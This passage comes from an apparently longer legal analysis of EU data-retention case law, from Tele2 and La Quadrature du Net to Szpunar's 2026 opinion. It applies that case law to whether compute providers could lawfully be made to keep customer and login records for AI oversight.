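The day after the Digital Rights Ireland judgment, the Swedish telecom company Tele2 Sverige told the national telecom regulator that it would stop retaining data within days and erase what it already held. The police complained, and in June 2014 an expert appointed by the justice minister concluded that the Court had not condemned general retention in principle, and that its extent had to be considered together with the rules on access, duration and security. The regulator then ordered Tele2 to resume retention, and Tele2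 challenged the order in court.

The United Kingdom had meanwhile passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014. Tom Watson, Peter Brice and Geoffrey Lewis challenged it and won in the High Court in 2015. The government appealed. The Court of Appeal was unsure how far the 2014 judgment applied to national laws and referred the case to the Court of Justice, noting that courts in six other member states had already declared retention laws invalid.

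| | 2006 directive | Swedish law | British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to keep data | All providers of public communications services | All providers of such services | Operators to which a minister sent a notice |
| Whose data | All users | All users | Potentially all users |
| Retention period | 6 to 24 months from the communication | 6 months from the end of the communication | Up to 12 months from the communication; for subscriber details, from the customer's departure or an earlier change in the details |
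| Grounds for access | Serious crime, as each state defined it | Included less serious offenses, particularly for subscriber details | Included any crime, public health and tax collection |
| Independent approval before access | Not required | Required for some requests | Required in a few cases, such as identifying a journalist's source |

Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe agreed with the Swedish expert on the main point. In his opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016), he argued that if the directive's breadth had been enough to invalidate it, the judges would have had no reason to examine its safeguards in such detail. He would have let member states require general retention only if they adopted every safeguard the Court had found missing in 2014, national courts were satisfied that nothing less intrusive would work as well, and the benefits outweighed the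 harm to a democratic society.

To show why the last condition was separate from necessity, he imagined a state that made every resident carry an implanted chip that let the authorities retrace the past year's movements. The chip might pass the necessity test if nothing else fought serious crime as effectively, but it would still be disproportionate because the harm would be so great.

### Why EU law applied to national retention laws

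The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so the Court first had to decide whether these laws came under EU law. The 2002 directive excludes the state's own activities in criminal law and national security. The Czech government argued that a retention law whose only purpose was to fight crime therefore fell outside the directive. The British government accepted that the directive covered retention but argued that it did not cover police access.

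The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016). Article 15 lets states make exceptions only on certain conditions, and those conditions would be pointless if every exception fell outside the directive. Retention laws also govern what private companies do with personal data, and so do access laws, because the company has to hand the data over. A state therefore could not avoid the Charter's requirements by replacing the EU's retention law with one of its own.

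### What the Court forbade and what it allowed

The Court held that EU law bars national laws that require "general and indiscriminate retention" of all users' traffic and location data, across all means of communication, to fight crime. Better safeguards could not make such a broad law lawful. The ruling settled the disagreement between Tele2 and the Swedish expert, and it departed from the advocate general's opinion.

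Much of the reasoning repeated the 2014 judgment, but the Court added an argument from the structure of the 2002 directive. The directive allows storage only as an exception to confidentiality, and a law that covers everybody all the time turns that exception into the rule. The Court also considered freedom of expression, which it had not needed to decide on in 2014. It reasoned that people may communicate less freely if they know that companies are recording their contacts.

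States could still pass laws requiring targeted data retention to fight serious crime. Such a law had to limit the categories of data, the means of communication, the people affected and the retention period to what was strictly necessary. It had to use objective evidence to identify a section of the public whose data were likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime. A state could do this by choosing areas where the evidence showed a high risk that people would prepare or commit such crimes.

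The Court set separate conditions for access, which apply whether retention is general or targeted. In criminal matters, authorities may consult the data only to fight serious crime and, as a rule, may consult only the data of people they suspect of involvement. They may consult other people's data in particular situations, such as when terrorism threatens vital national security interests and objective evidence suggests the data would help. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent administrative body must approve a reasoned request beforehand. The authorities must tell the people affected once doing so can no longer endanger the investigation. National law must also ensure that companies keep the data in the EU and irreversibly destroy it when the retention period ends.

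Both rulings concerned traffic and location data from electronic communications, not the customer records of compute providers. Since 2018, the court has treated some kinds of communications data more leniently than others.

### What the Court said about length of time

Neither judgment sets a maximum number of months. The Court's two objections to the retention period in 2014 were both about how lawmakers had chosen it. The directive made companies keep every kind of record for at least six months, whether or not some kinds, or some people's records, were more useful than others. It also let states go up to two years without requiring them to base their choice on objective criteria. On this reasoning, a state could more easily defend a longer period for one kind of record, chosen on good evidence, than a shorter period for all records, chosen for convenience.

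Cruz Villalón had wanted the Court of Justice of the European Union to go further. In his opinion in *Digital Rights Ireland and Seitlinger and Others*, he wrote that lawmakers needed to show a specific need for a longer period, since investigators would always prefer more data. He distinguished periods measured in months, which people experience as part of their present life, from periods measured in years, which they experience as memory. He admitted that this distinction was subjective, but he had heard no convincing argument for keeping the data longer than a year, and he considered the directive's two-year maximum incompatible with the Charter. He added that the directive already let states extend the maximum in special circumstances, which made two years harder to defend as the ordinary limit. The judges adopted neither his distinction nor the one-year limit.

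In the Swedish case, national law required companies to keep data for six months, the shortest period the directive allowed, and then erase it immediately. The Swedish court asked whether general retention might be lawful with that period and Sweden's rules on access and security. The Court of Justice ruled out general retention for fighting crime even under those conditions, and did not say whether six months would be acceptable in a targeted scheme.

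A shorter retention period does not solve the problem of breadth, because it reduces the number of records but not the number of people they cover. Suppose a phone company has a million customers who all make calls every month. If it keeps records for six months instead of two years, it holds about a quarter as many, but they still concern the same million people. Those people gain some protection, since six months of calls reveal less than two years of them and a thief would have less to steal. But the Court had objected to keeping records of people without any connection to a crime, and a shorter period does not change that.

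The directive would have failed even with a uniform six-month period. A single period would have removed the complaint about choosing within a range, but companies would still have kept every kind of data for the same time, and the rules on access and security would have been just as weak. The British law had similar problems with a 12-month period, and for subscriber details that period might not start until the customer left.

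Germany had argued that strict rules on one safeguard could make up for loose rules on another, comparing the safeguards to communicating vessels. Saugmandsgaard Øe rejected the idea. He pointed out that it would allow a state to keep encrypted data for only three months but let every public employee see them. The short period would not protect the population from abuse by officials.

He did mention one period that the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, had found reasonable. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it accepted that Russia could store intercepted communications for six months if the person concerned had not faced criminal charges, but objected that the authorities did not have to destroy plainly irrelevant material at once. Because that case concerned interception, it offers little support for keeping six months of records on everyone.

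The point about breadth still causes confusion. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a 2026 briefing for the European Parliament by Mildebrath and González Vidal, reports that some national authorities have regarded their laws as targeted because they limit the retention period. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and a network of cybercrime prosecutors and judges do not consider such a limit to be targeting in the Court's sense.

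### The objection that nobody can choose the right records in advance

Governments and police argue that targeted retention requires the impossible, because investigators generally learn whose communications matter only after a crime. Saugmandsgaard Øe said general retention lets them "examine the past". Surveillance of a suspect captures only what happens after the police identify that person. A preservation order can save older records, but only if the company still has them. The European Commission made the same argument in 2005 and added that investigators often need retained data to identify suspects.

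France told the Court that retained data had been extremely useful in finding the perpetrators of the January and November 2015 attacks and their accomplices. The data had also helped identify people who arranged for French residents to travel to conflict zones in Iraq and Syria. Estonia said that if a law covered only certain areas or services, criminals could move to others.

Saugmandsgaard Øe found these arguments persuasive, but he was also alarmed by what the same records made possible. An official with access to everyone's call records could almost instantly list all the people who had contacted a psychologist, or everyone who had made a call at a demonstration. Doing the same by reading messages would take enormous resources. Official requests for records were also common. Tele2 said it received about 10,000 a month, and an official report recorded more than 517,000 authorizations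 in the UK in 2014.

The Court accepted that such data could be valuable but not that this justified keeping everyone's. It said a state need not know in advance which individuals will matter, as long as it has objective evidence for choosing a group or an area. The police could then still look up past data on someone they had never suspected, if that person belonged to the group or had been in the area.

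This answers only part of the objection. Some serious crimes will involve people and places that no reasonable criterion would have picked out, and in those cases the records may be gone. The Court did not deny this, and in effect it decided that the Charter requires society to accept that loss. According to a 2023 French Senate report mentioned by Mildebrath and González Vidal, it is doubtful that the judges simply misunderstood police work, because about 20 member states had explained their operational needs to the Court in its most important retention cases.

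Many governments remain unconvinced. Courts in France, Belgium and the UK sent the Court new questions after Tele2 and, as eucrim's *AG: Data Retention Should Be Strictly Limited* reports, criticized its requirements as too demanding. González Vidal and Mildebrath's *Towards new EU data retention rules*, another 2026 briefing, lists Estonia among the states that still object. Estonia calls targeted retention technically impractical. A targeted law can also cover most of the population if its criteria are broad enough. Belgium and Denmark have passed laws they describe as targeted, but European Digital Rights, an association of civil liberties groups, considers them general retention in disguise.

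The EU has had no common retention law since 2014, and by mid-2026 the Commission was considering whether to propose one. In a 2025 survey, member states favored a system that would vary the retention period by type of data and add strict rules on access and security, but they did not firmly commit to the Court's standards for targeting. Their preferred system is close to the one Saugmandsgaard Øe proposed in 2016, which the judges did not accept.

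There is little evidence of how much investigations would lose without general retention. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, police forces could not give a 2020 study for the Commission reliable figures on how many cases had depended on communications data. An academic study published in 2026 examined 11 member states between 2000 and 2019 and found that crime fell, but not until at least a year after they introduced retention. This gives governments some support, but apparently not for the argument they made to the Court. The fall seemed to come less from arrests and prosecutions than from deterrence, because people believed the authorities were watching. In 2014 the Court had listed this feeling of being constantly watched as one of the harms of retention.

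## How later rulings tied retention to what the data reveal

Since 2018 the EU's Court of Justice has turned the ban in Tele2 into a graded system. The more a kind of data reveals about people's private lives, the more important a state's aim must be before it can make companies keep that data on everyone. A state may require phone and internet companies to keep customers' names and addresses to fight any crime, but it may require them to keep everyone's call and location records only when it faces a serious threat to national security. The rules for internet addresses fall between these two, and a 2024 judgment moved them closer to the rules for names and addresses.

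The reasoning began in *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), a case about a phone stolen in Spain. The police wanted to know who had used SIM cards in the phone over twelve days, and the investigating judge refused because the robbery did not count as a serious crime under Spanish law. The Court said that the names alone would not show whom those people had called or where they had been. The interference with their rights was therefore not serious, and fighting crime in general was enough to justify it.

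That case concerned access. In October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied the same test to retention in *La Quadrature du Net I*, named after a digital rights group that had challenged French law. The Court compares the seriousness of an interference with the importance of its aim. It ranks national security highest, then the fight against serious crime and serious threats to public security, and then crime in general. The table shows the position after the 2024 judgment. Any aim more important than the one listed also suffices.

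| Data | Whose data | Minimum aim | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity data | Everyone's | Any crime | No specific limit required |
| Internet addresses at the source of a connection, under watertight separation | Everyone's | Any crime | What is strictly necessary |
| The same addresses without watertight separation | Everyone's | Serious crime | What is strictly necessary |
| Traffic and location data | People or places chosen by objective criteria | Serious crime | What is strictly necessary, with extensions |
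| Traffic and location data | Everyone's | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | What is strictly necessary, renewable while the threat lasts |

The Court has never said how many months of retention are "strictly necessary." It lets states order companies to preserve traffic data they already hold if the data may help investigate a serious crime.

### Identity data

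The CJEU treats a customer's name and contact details as the least sensitive of these data because they do not show when, where, how often or with whom the customer communicated. In 2020 it held that a state may require companies to keep these details for all users "without imposing a specific time limit", even to investigate minor offenses. One condition is that authorities use the details only to identify someone and cannot link them to information about that person's communications.

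The Court held that the 2002 directive on electronic communications did not bar a retention law with no fixed period, but it still required clear rules and safeguards against abuse. The ruling does not entitle companies to keep names forever. The Court did not consider how the GDPR's storage limitation principle would apply to a company holding the details of customers who had left decades earlier.

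A period tied to the contract is safer, because the European Court of Human Rights approved one in *Breyer v. Germany* (January 2020). That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which the CJEU treats as a minimum when it interprets matching rights in the Charter. In *Breyer*, two brothers who used prepaid SIM cards objected to a law that made phone companies record every customer's name, address and date of birth. The companies had to keep these details until the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended. They therefore kept them for almost two years if a customer left in January, but for little more than a year if the customer left in December.

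The human rights court found no violation, by six votes to one. It considered the interference limited, though not trivial, and accepted the retention period because criminal investigations take time and may continue after a contract ends. It distinguished the German rule from the laws the CJEU had rejected, which covered traffic data. The dissenting judge thought the interference more serious and the limits on official access too weak. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, German companies still keep subscriber data for the length of the contract plus a year, although Germany has stopped applying its other retention duties.

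In April 2022, in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, the CJEU observed that EU law allows a state, in order to fight serious crime, to make sellers of prepaid SIM cards check each buyer's official identity documents, record the details and give the authorities access when needed. The remark suggests that the Court does not object to identifying every customer of a service in advance, as long as the records do not also show how each customer used it.

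### Traffic and location data

In the 2020 case, the British government and eight others argued that the 2002 directive did not cover national security. The EU treaties do leave national security to each member state, but the CJEU rejected the argument, largely for the reasons it had given in Tele2. It still gave the governments much of what they wanted by ruling that a state facing a serious threat to national security, such as terrorism, may order companies to keep traffic and location data on all users.

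This was hard to reconcile with Tele2, in which the Court had required a connection between the people whose data companies keep and the reason for keeping it. In 2020 the Court said that the existence of the threat could itself establish that connection. It tried to contain the exception by limiting each order to a foreseeable period and forbidding systematic retention. A court or an independent body must also be able to review the order and make a binding decision on whether the threat is real.

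A commentary excerpted in Statewatch's *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU* argues that the Court implicitly overruled its earlier case law. That overstates the change for crime, where the ban survived, but its criticism of the Court's reasoning is fair. A terrorist threat makes the state's need more urgent but doesn't make any particular customer's records more relevant.

The time limit has also proved weak where governments keep renewing their orders. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, say that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark. According to L. M. Landerer, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, a French public prosecutor has affirmed a continuous threat since 1994. France's highest administrative court and its Court of Cassation have accepted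 the French approach.

Governments next tried to bring serious crime under the same exception. In 2015 an Irish jury convicted Graham Dwyer of murdering Elaine O'Hara. Prosecutors had relied partly on phone records, which Irish law required companies to keep on everyone for two years. Dwyer challenged that law, and in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* the European Commission suggested treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The CJEU refused because it considered serious crime a general and permanent risk, whereas a threat to national security must be specific enough for a court to verify.

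Denmark argued that the police should at least be able to search records that companies were already keeping for national security. The Court rejected this argument too. Authorities may use retained traffic data only for the aim that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. Otherwise a state could keep everyone's records in the name of national security and use them for ordinary policing, and the ban would have little effect.

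The judgment made targeted retention easier. A state may choose areas by their average crime rate, without evidence that anyone is planning a particular crime there, and it may include busy places such as airports and stations. EU law generally leaves national courts to decide whether unlawfully retained evidence is admissible, and the Irish Supreme Court upheld Dwyer's conviction in 2024.

Germany's data retention law tested whether a short retention period could make a broad law acceptable. It required companies to keep internet and phone connection data for ten weeks and location data for four. It excluded the content of communications, the websites people visited, and email data, and it exempted about 1,300 bodies, such as telephone counseling services. SpaceNet, an internet provider, and Telekom Deutschland challenged the duty. SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general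 and indiscriminate retention* reports that the German court that referred the case thought it important that the law covered less data for a shorter time than the laws the CJEU had already rejected.

In September 2022 the CJEU held that the German law was nevertheless incompatible with EU law. Ten weeks is less than a tenth of the two years the 2006 directive allowed, but long enough to reveal a person's habits and relationships. Four weeks of location data can show where someone lives, works and spends the night. The Court considered the interference serious regardless of how long the data was kept, because the data as a whole allowed precise conclusions about private life. The exemption for counseling lines did little to limit the interference, since it did not cover lawyers, doctors or journalists.

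Germany also relied on its strict rules about access and security. As the law firm Wiggin reports, the Court again held that rules on access cannot remedy the interference that retention itself causes.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (February 2024). Slovenian phone companies had kept everyone's call records for 14 months, and prosecutors used some of them to convict a judge of taking bribes. The court found that the retention violated his right to private life, and that the authorities' access to and use of the records therefore did too. It accepted that such records could be of considerable importance to the police, even though it acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated this with empirical data. Stronger evidence of their usefulness might therefore not have saved the Slovenian law.

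### Internet addresses and watertight separation

An internet access provider assigns each connection an IP address and may later assign the same address to somebody else. If the police know that an illegal file came from an address at a certain time, they need the provider's record of who had it then. The CJEU noted in 2020 that the provider does not normally need that record for billing once the assignment ends. A provider with no legal duty to keep the record may therefore have deleted it before the police ask.

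The Court considered IP addresses at the source of a connection less sensitive than other traffic data because they do not reveal whom the user contacted. But anyone who can match an address to records of the websites visited from it can reconstruct a person's online activity. The Court therefore regarded keeping everyone's addresses as a serious interference. It allowed this only to combat serious crime, prevent serious threats to public security and protect national security. It did so partly because an address may be the only clue to an online offender, for example in cases of child sexual abuse material.

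France was using address records for a much less serious matter, online copyright infringement. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* describes the system run by the French agency Hadopi. Rights holders reported addresses from which people had shared copyrighted files, and the agency sent automated requests to internet providers for the subscribers' names and contact details. A subscriber received two warnings, and a third infringement could lead to legal action. Four associations challenged the decree behind the system in the CJEU case *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), known as *La Quadrature du Net II*. The CJEU heard the case as a full court, which happens only in exceptionally important cases, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025).

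Under the 2020 rule, France could not have made providers keep everyone's IP addresses to catch people sharing films. The Court reached a different result by considering how providers store the data. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, a notice from the Greek copyright agency OPI, general retention of IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference if national law ensures a "genuinely watertight separation" of the different kinds of data. If nobody can combine the addresses with other records to build a profile, the addresses serve only to identify a subscriber, and fighting any crime can justify keeping them.

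Providers must store identity data, IP addresses, other traffic data and location data separately, on a secure and reliable system. They may link an IP address to a name only through a technical process that keeps these categories separate. When the agency submits an IP address and a time, it should receive the subscriber's identity without any browsing history or location data. A public authority other than the one seeking the data must regularly check that the system works. The law must also limit the retention period to what is strictly necessary.

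Officials with access to the addresses may not use them to track what people do online. The agency can identify a subscriber without prior approval in an ordinary case, but repeated reports about the same person can suggest their politics or sexual orientation through the titles of shared files. A court or independent body must therefore review the request before the agency links a name to such files for a third time, and that review may not be fully automated.

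La Quadrature du Net, which lost the case, calls the judgment a major U-turn in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) and says it permits mass, automated access for petty purposes. Others see only a refinement of the earlier cases, or a ruling limited to unusual facts. M. Rojszczak, one of the academic critics in Mildebrath and González Vidal's survey, argues that the Court paid too little attention to the authorities' ability to combine data and draw inferences. This is a serious objection because the provider still holds all the data, and keeping them separate depends on its software, its staff and the quality of the inspections.

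How widely the judgment applies is now a political question. heise online's *Data Retention* reports that the Commission and most member states believe it makes retention laws possible again. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reads the judgment more narrowly. González Vidal and Mildebrath report its view that the reasoning on internet addresses cannot justify wider retention of more revealing data, such as traffic and location data.

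### Hosting providers and the GDPR

The 2020 judgment also dealt with companies outside telecommunications. France required hosting providers, which store customers' material online, to keep many kinds of records for a year. These included names, postal and email addresses, passwords and, for paid accounts, the type, amount, date and time of each payment. They also included connection and equipment identifiers, and the start and end times of connections and operations. Much of this matches the identity records and access logs that compute providers hold.

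The CJEU first had to decide which law applied. The 2002 directive covers services that consist wholly or mainly of carrying signals over networks, such as internet access. The GDPR applies to hosting services that do something else. Article 23 of the GDPR lets member states restrict some of its rights and duties for purposes such as fighting crime, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Court interpreted this article the same way as the exception in the 2002 directive. A state therefore cannot avoid the case law by placing the retention duty on a hosting company instead of a phone company.

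The Court held that Article 23 bars laws requiring hosting providers to keep, generally and indiscriminately, personal data relating to their services. Read alone, that would rule out requiring even names and addresses. But the Court also said that its findings on communications data apply to Article 23 with the necessary changes, and those findings allow a state to require identity data on everyone. The better reading is probably that the graded system covers hosting providers too, and that the French law failed because it required companies to keep so many kinds of data together. Otherwise a state could require phone companies, but not hosting companies, to keep customers' names. This is an inference, as the Court is not known to have applied the grades to a hosting provider.

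France rewrote its rules in 2021 on that assumption. Phone companies and hosting providers now keep identity data for five years after the contract ends. They keep other account details and payment information for one year after the contract ends or the account closes, and data identifying the source of a connection for one year after the connection. The earlier rules for hosting providers, which the CJEU considered in 2020, set a single one-year period. The Court has not ruled on whether five years for identity data is proportionate.

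### Advocate General Szpunar's proposal

Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled two retention laws after the CJEU's 2014 and 2020 judgments, and civil society groups are now challenging a third, adopted in 2022. The case before the CJEU, *Académie Fiscale*, concerns the part of that law covering data that companies keep to detect fraud, malicious use of their networks and security breaches. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, says the duty lasts 12 months. The Constitutional Court had already upheld most of the rest of the law, including retention in selected areas, which according to Berthélémy and Lund cover almost the whole country. The case therefore will not settle whether such broad targeting is lawful.

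Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who had also advised the Court in the Hadopi case, gave his opinion on September 3, 2026. According to the CJEU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would extend the watertight separation required for internet addresses to all traffic and location data. National law could then require companies to keep such data on everyone for any of the purposes listed in the 2002 directive, including fighting crime. Throughout the retention period, the separation would have to prevent anyone from combining the categories of data, so that no one could draw precise conclusions about people's private lives from them. Retention would still have to be limited to what is strictly necessary.

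Szpunar's argument is partly practical. As Berthélémy and Lund recount it, the graded system makes companies keep several overlapping sets of records, one for national security, another for serious crime and another for lesser offenses. Each extra set costs money and gives thieves another target. His solution would let a company keep a single set of records under one set of technical rules.

Szpunar nevertheless concluded that several of the Belgian rules were incompatible with EU law. They allowed companies to keep a very broad range of traffic and location data without technical measures to separate them. In some circumstances, companies could also decide which data they needed and extend the retention period, so he considered the rules too unclear. He added that the Belgian court could not keep them in force temporarily while lawmakers wrote new ones. In his view, a retention law must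 itself define which records are kept and for how long, even if it adopts watertight separation.

Berthélémy, of European Digital Rights, and Lund, of the Danish group IT-Pol, replied on November 20, 2026. They accept that the present rules are complicated but blame the exceptions the Court has added since 2020. They would simplify the law by returning to stricter standards rather than lowering them, as Szpunar would. Szpunar also thinks the aim of fighting crime should not by itself rule out general retention. They answer that governments have argued this since 2014 and the Court has consistently rejected it.

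Their criticism is stronger for call records than for internet addresses. To identify an internet subscriber, an investigator only needs to link an address at a given time to a name. A call record already connects two people. A year of calls from one number can reveal the caller's doctor, lawyer and lover, even if the company stores the caller's name and location elsewhere. Splitting the data more finely might prevent this, but the police want the records so they can learn who contacted whom. It may therefore be very hard to meet Szpunar's conditions for call records without making the records useless, though the conditions could suit data that reveal less when stored alone.

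The judges began deliberating after Szpunar delivered his opinion. In late November, Berthélémy and Lund were still urging them not to follow it, and they are not known to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The planned EU retention law

The Commission has been preparing for a possible new law while the case is pending. It announced an impact assessment in April 2025 and collected public comments until September. It planned to finish the assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and, if the results supported a law, to propose one by the end of June. González Vidal and Mildebrath reported in July that the Commission had not published the results and that at least one influential member state had reservations. As of early December 2026, no proposal is known to have appeared.

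The Council of the EU's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025) summarizes a discussion among member states and written comments from fifteen of them. Most states wanted companies to keep data for one year, and never for less than six months. Some wanted longer periods for complex investigations or very serious crimes, and some wanted the EU to set only a minimum that states could exceed. Most were open to different periods for different kinds of data, though they noted that this would make the rules harder for companies to apply. Existing national periods vary widely. Italian companies in effect keep traffic data for six years for investigations of organized crime and terrorism, which Italy's data protection authority considers disproportionate.

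Evidence on the age of data when police request them only partly supports a one-year retention period. Figures that member states gave the Commission for a 2011 evaluation suggested that about 90 percent of the data were six months old or less at the first request, and about 70 percent were three months old or less. In a 2020 study, police most often asked for data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and for data three to six months old in countries without it. Part of that difference probably arises because police have little reason to request records that companies have already deleted. The figures also provide little information about offenses discovered late, such as some frauds and cybercrimes, for which some police forces want longer retention periods.

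Member states also want the law to cover more companies, and most favored the broadest possible scope. The comments named hosting providers and cloud storage services, along with many others ranging from messaging apps to carmakers. One reason is the e-Evidence Regulation, which since August 2026 has let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce or preserve data. Several states want the retention law to cover at least the same services, because a production order is useless if the provider hasn't kept the data.

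The European Data Protection Board has warned that retention duties covering every company that handles data could amount to mass surveillance. Microsoft, which rents out computing power and runs communications services, supports a common EU framework but wants it limited to basic subscriber information and traffic data that providers already hold. It also suggested exempting companies that sell only to other businesses, where the duties would be disproportionate. This exemption could put much of the market for rented AI chips outside the law, because the largest customers are companies.

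## Whether the rulings reach cloud and data-center records

Whether a law could make compute providers keep customer records, with or without an exemption for business customers, depends on how far the telecom rulings extend. The argument that they extend to rented chips requires that EU data protection law govern the records, and that the records be about people and reveal something of their private lives. It also requires that the duty to keep records cover customers in general, and that its aim be too weak to justify such broad coverage. Each premise holds only for some records and customers. Courts have examined these premises only in cases about phones, websites, farm subsidies and similar matters, so applying them to compute requires inference.

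### Which law governs a rented chip

The 2002 directive behind the Tele2 ruling originally covered only services that mainly carry signals, but a customer who rents a chip is paying for computation. In a 2019 case about Gmail, the Court held that Google was not mainly carrying signals, even though it split messages into packets and sent them out. EU lawmakers later brought email and messaging under the directive because people use them to communicate, which is not true of a training cluster. A provider that also sells a private network link to the data center may count as a telecom company for that link alone.

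The GDPR governs the rest. The case law still applies under the 2020 ruling on French hosting providers, but the objection in Tele2 that general retention turned an exception into the rule is weaker under the GDPR. Storage limitation there depends on the purpose of keeping the data, and a new law can supply a purpose.

The GDPR also lets states require retention for more aims than the directive does. The directive has a closed list, chiefly security and fighting crime. Article 23 of the GDPR adds regulatory inspection and other important public interests. A state could therefore make compute providers keep records to help it supervise AI developers, an aim that would not justify keeping phone records.

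Supporters of compute oversight would gain little by relying on Article 6 of the GDPR instead of Article 23. Article 6 lets any company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, and the law that creates the obligation may set storage periods, but that law must be proportionate. The French hosting decree also created a legal obligation, and the Court still tested it under Article 23.

The Court's reasoning also extends beyond communications. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about the passenger data that governments collect from airlines, it rejected keeping every passenger's data for five years, although it accepted an initial six months. Compute providers therefore could not rely on being outside the telecom sector.

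### Whose records they are

Most large customers are companies, and the Charter protects companies' data much less than people's. The leading case is *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010). EU rules required member states to publish every farm subsidy recipient's name, municipality and exact amount received on a searchable website. A German farmer and a farming partnership objected. The CJEU held that a company can invoke the rights to private life and data protection against such publication only if its official name identifies one or more people, as the partnership's name did.

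The Court annulled the publication duty for individuals but upheld it for companies, including those named after their owners. It reasoned that companies already have to publish more about themselves, and that checking every company's name for a person would place an unreasonable burden on the authorities. The second reason applies well to compute records, since a provider with thousands of corporate customers would also have to check each name. The first applies less well because companies do not generally have to publish their chip-hours.

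Companies have some protection from other sources. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax inspectors demanded a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the companies could invoke the right to respect for their premises and correspondence, but it gave the state more latitude because the applicants were not individuals, and it found no violation. EU law also protects trade secrets. A company could use these protections to challenge a badly secured archive or an unlimited demand for records, but it would have a much weaker case against retention itself.

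People named in records about a company keep their data protection rights. In *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), a Czech applicant asked who had signed the contracts and certificates for COVID-19 tests, and the health ministry blacked out details of the people who signed the certificates for the companies. The CJEU held that such people's names and signatures are personal data, even when the only purpose of disclosing them is to show who may act for the company. The same must be true of the directors, owners and account administrators in a compute provider's files. Google describes its service data, which includes usernames, job titles and IP addresses, as personal information.

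That brings these records under the GDPR, but it does not make keeping them a serious interference. In *Manni* (2017), the former head of a dissolved Italian company wanted his details removed from the public company register. The Court found no general right to erasure after a set time, partly because the register held few details and people who trade through a company know they must disclose them. A director's name in a provider's file is no more sensitive than one in a public register, but a copy of the director's passport is more sensitive.

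Sole traders have full protection for all their records, including invoices, because the Court held in *Schecke* that professional activity can be part of private life. The hypothetical researcher who rents one H100 has the same protection.

Records on small laboratories are harder to classify. According to the Court, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. If one engineer starts all of a laboratory's jobs, its hourly usage records show when that engineer works. The same kind of records from a company with 300 engineers would not reveal any particular person's hours. A provider often cannot tell how many engineers start a customer's jobs, so it would be prudent to treat detailed records on small companies as personal data.

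### What three levels of detail reveal

Suppose a laboratory with four staff rents 64 H100 chips and uses 20,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, which costs $47,000 at the price assumed earlier. The provider could keep a single total, a figure for each hour, or an entry for every login. The table assumes each person logs in ten times on each of 22 working days.

| Record | Entries in the month | What it could reveal about people | What it could reveal about the business |
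|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly total | 1 | Almost nothing | Spending, growth, and the most computation a training run could have used |
| Hourly use | 720 | When the team tends to work; in a one-person firm, when that person works | When a long run started, stopped or failed |
| Every login, with name, time and internet address | 880 | Each person's hours, absences, travel and work from home | Team size, new hires, departures and possibly outside partners |

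The monthly total is enough to estimate computation. With the earlier assumptions about chip speed and utilization, 20,000 chip-hours come to about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the EU threshold of 10^25. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep high-level information of this kind. Hourly figures add evidence about the type of work. If all 64 chips ran without a break for ten days, they used 15,360 of the 20,000 chip-hours, which suggests a training run. The hourly figures are the most valuable part of the file to a rival, but they contain little about anyone's private life.

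The login records have barely more entries than the hourly figures but reveal far more about people. A year of them might show that one engineer never works on Saturdays, that another stopped connecting for four months, and that a third often connects from another city. A reader might guess someone's religion, health or relationships from these patterns. The CJEU has repeatedly relied on the possibility of such inferences when calling retention a serious interference with fundamental rights.

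Login records may also be less sensitive than phone records. A phone company's records show whom a customer contacted, while every entry in a compute provider's log records a connection to the provider itself. The Court allowed wider retention of internet addresses partly because an address alone does not identify the other party to a communication. In *CCOO* (2019), the Court also held that EU law requires member states to make employers set up a system to measure each worker's daily working time.

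But a working-time sheet does not give the employee's location, and employers do not usually keep one for investigators to search years later. The logs also combine names, addresses and times in one file, which watertight separation is meant to prevent. Keeping linked login records for months is therefore probably a serious interference, though less serious than keeping call and location records for as long.

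The comparison assumes that a provider records only how customers reach their own accounts. But some customers use rented chips to run a chatbot or website for the public. If a retention law also covered the public's connections to those services, the provider would be storing information about how people who aren't its customers use an online service, and the case for applying the telecom rulings would be much stronger.

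### Whether a compute threshold is targeting

A duty to keep login records for every cloud customer would be general retention in the ordinary sense of the term. It would cover a researcher, a shop that hosts its website in the cloud and a hospital that stores its files there, even if they had no connection to a dangerous AI model. The 2024 US proposal was close to this for foreign customers because it had no size threshold.

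Supporters of a narrower duty can argue that a compute threshold is a form of targeting. It is objective, and providers already measure compute use. It also relates directly to the activity the law is meant to supervise, since a very large training run requires a very large amount of computation. According to the Council of the EU, some member states point out that the CJEU has not ruled out criteria other than place and person. The Court said in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* that states may use other criteria if they are objective and non-discriminatory.

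*Schecke* offers some support for a compute threshold. Member states had argued that publishing only the larger subsidies would mislead taxpayers into thinking all the recipients were big. The Court answered that lawmakers should have considered limiting publication by the amount, frequency or duration of the aid. A compute threshold is a limit by amount. But the case was about publication, and the Court was considering how to spare small recipients, not whether a large payment made anyone suspect.

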